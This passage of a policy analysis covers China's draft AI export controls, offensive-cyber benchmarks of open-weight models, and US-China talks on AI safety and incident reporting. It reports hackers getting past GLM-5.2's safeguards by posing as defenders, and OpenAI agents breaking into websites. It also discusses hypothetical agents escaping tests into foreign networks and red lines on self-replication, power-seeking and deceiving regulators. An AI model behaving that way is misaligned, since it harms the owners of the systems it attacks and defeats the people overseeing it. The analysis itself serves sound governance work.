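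The draft separately covers models trained on "important data", a legal class of information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. The Straits Times reads the draft as covering only models that meet both this condition and the one on model size, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal and ChinaTalk say either is enough.

ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, found that no released Chinese model had crossed the first threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models had crossed the second threshold, including Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. More will probably cross it, since Alibaba has announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

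GLM-5.3 is well below the size threshold, so a model like it would need a licence mainly because of its rankings. Size is also a poor guide to danger. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so a regulator who looked only at the number of parameters would have missed the doubling of the ExploitBench score. The ranking test is better in this respect, but the draft does not name the rankings that count, and rankings often differ.

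The draft also treats the same restricted model differently depending on how it reaches foreign users. The table is based on the ministry's published answers, which IT之家 reprints, and on Jincheng Tongda & Neal's reading of them.

| How the model reaches foreign users | What they receive | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| API, website or app | Answers | No technology export licence |
| Lightweight version on a device | A small version of the model | No technology export licence |
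| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | Answers; the developer keeps control of the weights | Automatic licence possible |
| Delivery to a foreign customer | Weights | Licence |
| New open release | Weights, for everyone | Automatic licence |
| Weights already public | Weights, for everyone | Outside the controls |

Published weights such as those of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are therefore not covered, but a new open release of a restricted model would be. A company supplying a restricted model's weights to a single foreign hospital, which officials could check, would need an ordinary licence, while a developer releasing the same weights to everyone, including people officials could not check, would get an automatic one. This is the wrong way round for safety. The arrangement makes more sense as a way to monitor technology leaving the country without giving up the open-source policy.

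Much depends on how automatic the licence turns out to be. The ministry says that companies will mostly be able to export as soon as they report (即报即出). Colville points out in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology exports. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days.

Some early evidence suggests that the interim system allows releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to a state broadcaster's social media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. But registration is a lighter requirement than a licence, and the account does not mention any safety test.

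The exclusion for published technology may even make releases less safe temporarily. ChinaTalk notes that companies have an incentive to rush out models that exceed the thresholds before the rule becomes final. If they do, they will probably spend less time on the kind of tests Z.ai promised.

The outright bans could have more effect on dangerous models. One covers AI that writes malicious code and disguises it from security software, if the AI passes set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. According to Colville, this entry also covers self-replication. An automatic licence doesn't help with a banned technology, so if officials applied the entry to a general-purpose model, its developer could not publish the weights.

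It is unclear whether they would. A model like GLM-5.3 can search for vulnerabilities, and technology for that would need only a licence, but the same skills may help the model write an attack. A developer would argue that it had built a tool for finding vulnerabilities. To decide, officials would need a test of what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards.

### Safety or protection of technology

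MOFCOM gives safety as its first reason for controlling AI exports. It says non-state groups could use malicious-code technology against sensitive systems, and that the controls should prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Its second reason is to encourage openness and cooperation. MOFCOM does not mention protecting a commercial lead in AI.

Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* say that updates to China's export-control catalogue are necessary to protect national security and prevent the outflow of core technologies. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* cites American investment rules that pushed a Chinese AI video company to move its team and technology to the United States. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, calls the listed technologies China's core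 family assets and describes the controls as a bargaining chip against American controls.

The contents of the list support both explanations. Safety concerns can justify a ban on exporting automated attack tools, whoever leads the market. Licences for chip designs mostly protect technology. The rule on large models also fits that purpose better than safety, because a company could need a licence for a model that ranks among the ten safest in the world. A regulator worried about accidents or criminals would want such a model to spread.

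ChinaTalk also connects the registration rules to Manus, the Chinese-founded agent company whose foreign takeover Beijing reversed. Companies now have to register when a listed technology would pass to a foreign owner or controller, whether or not the technology is dangerous. Officials may not see protecting technology from foreign control and preventing danger as separate aims. Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, and *anquan* is broad enough to cover both. But a licence that protects a company's secrets is not evidence that anyone has tested its model.

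### The dispute over openness

Officials say that China can share AI widely and still keep the most dangerous technology under control. They promise extra help with exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and say they want to support AI in developing countries. The automatic licence puts this approach into practice, but it would make releases safer only if officials looked at test results before issuing it. Colville thinks the priority for now is monitoring. He adds that the ministries would gain power to delay, block or channel future releases, under rules vague enough to cover almost any advanced open-source AI. A licence might also be needed for software that isn't a model, such as DeepSeek's DeepInfer, which helps models run faster.

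The developer Z.ai argued for open release when it launched GLM-5.3, writing that a world with open "attack surfaces" must also have "an open shield". The same day, it announced a programme that lets maintainers of open-source projects, who often work unpaid, have a GLM model scan their code. This is a real benefit, but Z.ai runs the model itself, and its partner programme also worked before the weights were public. Defenders who only need a scan can therefore get much of this protection without an open release.

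Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after its July break-in because guardrails on American models blocked its requests for help. A company investigating a breach may also not want to send its private records to any outside service, Chinese or American. The security firm Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for near-frontier cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. American companies could meet some of these defenders' needs by giving verified defenders models with fewer restrictions. But the companies would still decide who counts as a defender, and a small foreign hospital would probably wait longer for approval than a large American bank.

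Critics answer that attackers get the same help. In the same Axios report, security researchers describe Russian-language forums where hackers discussed how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. Some only had to tell the model that they wanted to protect their company from an attack. Hackers who run GLM-5.2 privately can do this without risking the account ban they might face on ChatGPT. In August, Axios also reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

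Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint, who told Axios about the forums, was less alarmed by the attacks themselves. He said that many of the AI-written attack programs researchers had found in real use were not very good, and that few criminals had the skill to expand their work greatly with AI. Criminals also use closed models. Anthropic found that a group had used Claude to look for flaws in a security product. However, Baker was speaking before GLM-5.3, and his argument assumes that attackers need skill of their own. Z.ai's ExploitGym results suggest that they will need less, since GLM-5.3 completed more than three times as many attack tasks as the model Baker was discussing.

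## Technical safety talks with other countries

Anyone abroad can download a Chinese open-weight model, and an American AI agent that escapes from a test could enter a Chinese network, so each country depends partly on safety work done in the other. Chinese officials discuss these dangers with other governments, above all the American one, and Chinese scientists write reports and joint statements with foreign colleagues. China has also set up its own institutions for other countries to join or deal with. The scientists have done most of the technical work so far, but only governments can make developers act on it.

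### Talks with the United States

The Biden administration was the first to ask for talks on AI safety. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was unreceptive at first because it was unhappy about American export controls. It changed its mind after realising that the world expected the two strongest AI powers to show leadership, and that it had little to lose by talking.

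| Date | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Diplomats and technology officials | An exchange of concerns, with no joint statement |
| November 2024, Lima | Xi and Biden | Humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026, Beijing | Xi and Trump | AI returned to the agenda, but officials held no separate dialogue on it until September |
| September 2026, United States | Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, then Xi and Trump | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
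| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Xi and Trump | An oral understanding on military AI, according to Bessent |
| 27 November 2026 | Negotiators for the next AI dialogue | Planned, outcome unclear |

In Geneva, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The Lima statement achieved more because it concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which very few people can make. But it did not limit the use of AI in early-warning systems. If such a system shows that missiles will land in ten minutes, a president still decides whether to retaliate, but may have no time to check whether the warning is correct.

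The second Trump administration initially had no interest in such talks, and senior officials mocked the idea of AI safety. Gewirtz attributes their change of attitude to Anthropic's briefings on its Mythos model in spring 2026, which convinced officials that dangerous capabilities already existed. In the same conversation, held as the Beijing summit began, Matt Sheehan said he thought the American side was the one pushing the topic. He had heard conflicting accounts of the Chinese reaction to Mythos, with some officials seeing it as one more cybersecurity problem and others seeming shaken and wanting to talk.

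China's Ministry of Commerce calls the September meeting between China and the US their "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, but this was the first meeting between trade negotiators, held under the countries' trade consultation mechanism.

### An incident channel without a definition

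The leaders announced the results during Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which gives China's version of the agreement, says the two sides will exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

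The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "AI", and that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use his term. China's foreign ministry wrote "China-US AI Dialogue". The difference could cause confusion because superintelligence in the researchers' sense does not exist yet, so no current incident would fall within the scope of an incident channel limited to it.

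Both sides still have to decide what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who will answer at each end. A channel would be most useful in the case that the researcher Christopher LaRoche describes, where AI agents enter sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure by accident and the government responsible needs to assure the other that it is not attacking.

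A government could easily mistake an AI agent's hack for a state attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, the Ministry of State Security would probably have suspected American intelligence. A call from US officials could help, but only if they could explain which agent was responsible, what it had accessed and whether OpenAI had stopped it. A denial alone would do little to reassure Beijing, since a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it.

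A list of possible subjects for November appeared in Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster. People involved in the negotiations told the account that time had been short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems at the next meeting. It sees three ways forward:

- **Grading risks.** The two sides would agree on what makes a risk major and which kinds of behaviour by a model amount to a serious loss of control.
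- **Reporting incidents.** They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report.
- **Widening the talks.** They would place AI governance in a broader framework and let more countries be heard.

The second item goes well beyond a hotline, since it includes consequences for failing to report. It would also be awkward for China, because Chinese rules do not clearly require developers to report a model that escapes a test without causing serious damage, and Beijing cannot pass on reports it does not receive. An agreement with Washington might give Chinese regulators a reason to make such reports mandatory.

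American expectations overlapped with this list. About a week before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. In September, Bessent had also named runaway agents as a subject, according to a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily.

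### Whether the November exchange took place

Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but this does not seem to have been the promised exchange. Five days later, a Caixin opinion piece by Gilad Abiri still described the next dialogue as due that month. He argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the dialogue, and that their teams had met in person and online to settle the agenda and participants. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead, who attended or what they agreed.

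At his meeting with Trump, Xi asked for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said on American television that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

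The first statement covers every military decision, including which of a thousand drone images an analyst should look at, while the second covers only major actions. Human involvement is also ambiguous, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, because it could mean that a commander approves a whole operation once or confirms each strike separately. The Czech report adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account does not mention limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* likewise finds no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

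The agreement Bessent described covers far more weapons than the Lima statement, but it is weaker because it was oral and only one side has described it. His account may still be accurate, since leaders often agree on more than their officials write down.

### Who would answer the call

Neither government has a single body that can test a frontier model, act on a security threat and negotiate abroad. The table shows how each divides the work.

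| Task | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among others | CAISI, in the Commerce Department |
| Security and intelligence | MSS and the Ministry of Public Security | Intelligence agencies and the FBI |
| Diplomacy | Foreign ministry | State Department |
| Leading the 2026 dialogue | Vice Premier He Lifeng, under the trade mechanism | Treasury |

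Suppose a Chinese agent escapes a test in Hangzhou and enters the computers of an American hospital. The developer knows what the agent was supposed to do, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could help reconstruct what it did. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could order the developer to shut it down. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) would want to control what foreigners learned. If the message went through the trade negotiators, they would need facts from one institution and permission from another before telling the Treasury anything. The Treasury would then need American specialists to judge whether the explanation was credible, and the agent could do a great deal of damage in the meantime.

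To fix this, the two governments could each name a duty officer with engineers on call and permission to share a short list of facts without asking a minister. This would be faster than creating one large agency on each side. The governments could agree on the list in advance and rehearse with invented incidents. The hard part would be persuading security agencies to give up control over information during a possible attack.

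The trade mechanism has advantages, since He Lifeng and Bessent already meet regularly and can speak for their leaders. But the same officials argue about tariffs, minerals and chips, and a dispute over any of these issues could interrupt safety work. The US Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the summit. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures and that the trade truce has a January deadline. Chinese engineers may be reluctant to discuss their models' weaknesses with a department that decides which chips they can buy.

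Sheehan had low expectations for a hotline even before the governments agreed on one. He would rather see technical staff discuss how they test models for dangerous capabilities. He thinks this would help the United States because Chinese laboratories are far behind American ones in testing for frontier risks. He says Chinese companies already have so many compulsory checks that they add few voluntary ones, whereas American companies historically had few legal duties and put more effort into voluntary tests.

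Sharing test methods can be risky because learning how to test for a capability can help a laboratory build it. For example, a realistic set of computer networks can measure how good a model is at hacking, but a developer can also use the networks to train it. Testers could keep the networks and the answers to themselves and still tell each other which dangers they test for, how long experts try to get around the safeguards, and whether they run tests with the safeguards off. Sheehan thinks testers can share fairly high-level information of this kind. Sharing it might also make the CAC less suspicious of foreign test reports.

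### Scientists, red lines and the international report

Chinese scientists have had fewer obstacles to working with foreigners. Their best-known meetings began around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, through misuse or problems controlling them, and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The declaration was a political statement and did not specify any safety tests.

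The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts worked on the first full edition, which came out in January 2025. China was among the 30 countries that nominated members to the report's advisory panel, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University were senior advisers. The report is useful to negotiators because it separates what researchers know from what they still dispute. It deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so a government can endorse the science without committing to a policy.

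A smaller group of leading Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and Yao, has gone further through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines that no AI system should cross. The last column of the table compares these red lines with tests that Chinese and foreign researchers have since run.

| Red line | What the scientists want to rule out | How well testers can check it |
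|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | A system can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for both |
| Seeking power | A system acts to increase its own influence unduly | Poorly, since "unduly" is a matter of judgment |
| Help with weapons | A system greatly increases someone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | Experts can test knowledge, but not safely test a finished weapon |
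| Cyberattacks | A system can carry out an attack by itself that causes serious financial loss or similar harm | Simulated networks give a partial answer |
| Deception | A system can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four | Hardest of all, because a good deceiver passes the test |

The framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published 16 months later covers most of these dangers and sets thresholds and consequences for them. This overlap shows that Chinese and foreign specialists broadly agree on what to look for, which would make a technical exchange between governments much easier to start. It doesn't prove that the Beijing statement caused the tests, because Western developers were working on similar lists.

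The red lines do not yet work as rules. Someone could argue that Kimi K3 crossed the fourth line by completing a simulated attack on a company network, because the line concerns what a system is able to do. Moonshot could answer that the network had no active defences, that a person chose the target and that nobody lost money. The statement does not name anyone who could settle the argument. At a later meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, which addresses part of the problem.

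These exchanges have also affected policy inside China. Senior Chinese figures attended the Bletchley summit and signed a 2023 statement comparing AI to other threats of extinction. Singer and colleagues find that this made safety a more respectable policy subject in China, though still less important than growth. On their account, concern about AI safety reached Chinese institutions from abroad through people who had taken part in international debates, without any treaty.

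### CnAISDA, China's answer to the safety institutes

Some of those people launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development first and uses the term "research network", which is more accurate than "association".

The network joins existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which are both under MIIT. Tsinghua is at its centre and supplies its address and telephone number. The network's leading figures include Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and State Council adviser Xue Lan.

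CCID was the surprising member of the network because it had little record in AI safety. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry association, and also works with the defence industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may represent the development side in a network whose other members specialise in safety. If the second explanation is right, the government applied its "development and security" formula to the network's membership as well as its name.

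| Function | British and American institutes | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Represents its country in talks with other institutes | Yes | Yes, its main task |
| Gives the government expert advice | Yes | Yes |
| Concentrates on catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes |
| Tests frontier models itself | Yes | No, although some members do |
| Conducts its own technical research | Yes | Mostly through its members |
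| Has a clear place in government | Yes | No |

CnAISDA's structure as a network suits Beijing because it gives foreigners someone to talk to without favoring one of several rival Chinese institutions or giving any of them power over companies. The disadvantage for foreign testers is that CnAISDA cannot order a company to hand over an unreleased model or guarantee that a regulator will act on a bad result. China was not a founding member when safety institutes from other countries formed an international network in November 2024 and began joint testing exercises.

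Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the network had official support, but they could not say exactly how it was connected to the government. A month later, a second set of company pledges carried its name. Its standing at the end of 2026 is less certain. When Washington became interested in AI safety again, Beijing gave the talks to He Lifeng's trade team, and the Chinese commerce ministry's account of the first round does not mention CnAISDA. The network's experts may have advised the negotiators privately. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of its members, has meanwhile gained more direct influence on Chinese rules as chair of TC260's working group on AI security.

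### The 2025 action plan and WAICO

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, China also offered other governments a programme and an organisation. The programme, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, covers 13 subjects, most of them about spreading the benefits of AI through infrastructure, data, open innovation and help for developing countries. Its passage on safety contains proposals for measures that Chinese officials were also developing at home: timely risk assessments, management by category and grade, a testing system, shared information about threats and emergency response.

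Negotiators could use the plan as an agenda, but it does not specify who should write the tests, or who would receive information about threats and how quickly. It supports the United Nations as the main forum, where many developing countries back China and agreement on technical detail is usually slow.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) could in principle do some of this work. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the same conference, and it was founded in Shanghai a year later. The original Chinese proposal gave it three purposes: to deepen cooperation on innovation, to narrow the gap between countries with and without advanced AI, and to coordinate governance, which is where safety mainly falls.

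Chinese authorities have so far used WAICO in ways that fit that order. TC260 names it as a platform for global rules in the third version of the national risk framework, and the commerce ministry promises WAICO members extra help with technology exports. It is unclear whether the organisation has begun any safety testing or research of its own. A useful early project would be a shared set of tests in languages that developers often neglect, since a safeguard that works in Chinese and English may fail in Swahili. Member governments could run these tests on open-weight models without asking the developer for access.

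WAICO also gives Beijing an alternative to forums that Western governments started. On 23 October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to govern AI well together, and should discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian's third topic, a wider framework, would help link the bilateral talks to this larger ambition for global rules. But the two are hard to combine when an incident has to stay secret, because two governments can discuss an unrepaired flaw in a power grid much more safely than several dozen can.

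### Shared danger, status or access to chips

People who favour narrow cooperation argue that each country is exposed to the other's mistakes. Gewirtz says the two countries' vulnerability rises with their capabilities, so neither can escape the danger by getting far enough ahead. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, adds that Chinese developers will have something like Mythos within a year or so, and that criminals inside China could then use it too. The American government would then benefit from good Chinese safety tests, even if it distrusted Beijing's motives. China would benefit too, and its security minister has already warned about what Mythos could do to Chinese infrastructure.

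China and the United States share some fears about AI more than others. Sheehan suggested that Beijing worries less than Washington about foreign terrorists with biological weapons because Beijing's fears centre on the United States. Gewirtz called this a bad explanation, since Xi's government plans for the worst more than almost any other. He thinks Chinese officials took these weapons less seriously because they doubted that AI would add much to the threat, and that this may be changing. If he is right, good evidence could bring the two sides closer, which would be harder if they differed over whom they fear. Cyberattacks and runaway agents are better subjects for early talks because both governments have already named them as dangers.

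Others think Beijing mainly wants status. Gewirtz's own account of the Biden years partly supports this view, because China agreed to talk when it saw a chance to appear as a leader without giving up much. Singer and colleagues think the government probably backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted a place in international discussions, though they also believe that many of the experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe. CnAISDA's emphasis on representing China abroad, with no power to test models at home, fits the status explanation well.

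A government can do useful safety work even if its motive is reputation. If Chinese laboratories adopt better tests because their leaders want respect abroad, the tests still find the same flaws. Seeking status becomes a problem when a government can earn it just by appearing to cooperate, as may happen when two leaders promise human control and leave the details for later.

The evidence for the claim about technology is weaker. The strongest is that China brought up American restrictions in Geneva and now conducts the AI dialogue through the same mechanism as its trade talks. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says stopping the escalation of export controls is very important for China and calls Trump "Xi's best option". Friendly talks on AI could help Xi stay on good terms with Trump.

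Yet China has been slow to buy some of the chips already available to it. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He attributes this to their effort to build their own supply, and Gewirtz notes that Chinese regulators have stopped laboratories from buying Nvidia chips. Beijing may still want better chips or fewer restrictions. But if safety talks were mainly a way to get chips, China would have had a reason to push for talks in spring 2026, when Sheehan thought the pressure was coming from Washington. And Xi still asked for coordination on AI risks in November, three days after the latest restrictions.

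American motives are mixed too. Bessent praised the understanding on military AI, but in the same interview he called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow the talks. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

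Exchanging test methods or reporting an embarrassing incident would require less trust than a treaty, but both have real drawbacks for a government, and one interested only in appearances would probably do neither. If Beijing told Washington about the next Chinese AI agent to escape a test before foreign researchers found out, that would be much better evidence of its intentions than another statement about human control. The same would be true of Washington if it told Beijing about an American incident.
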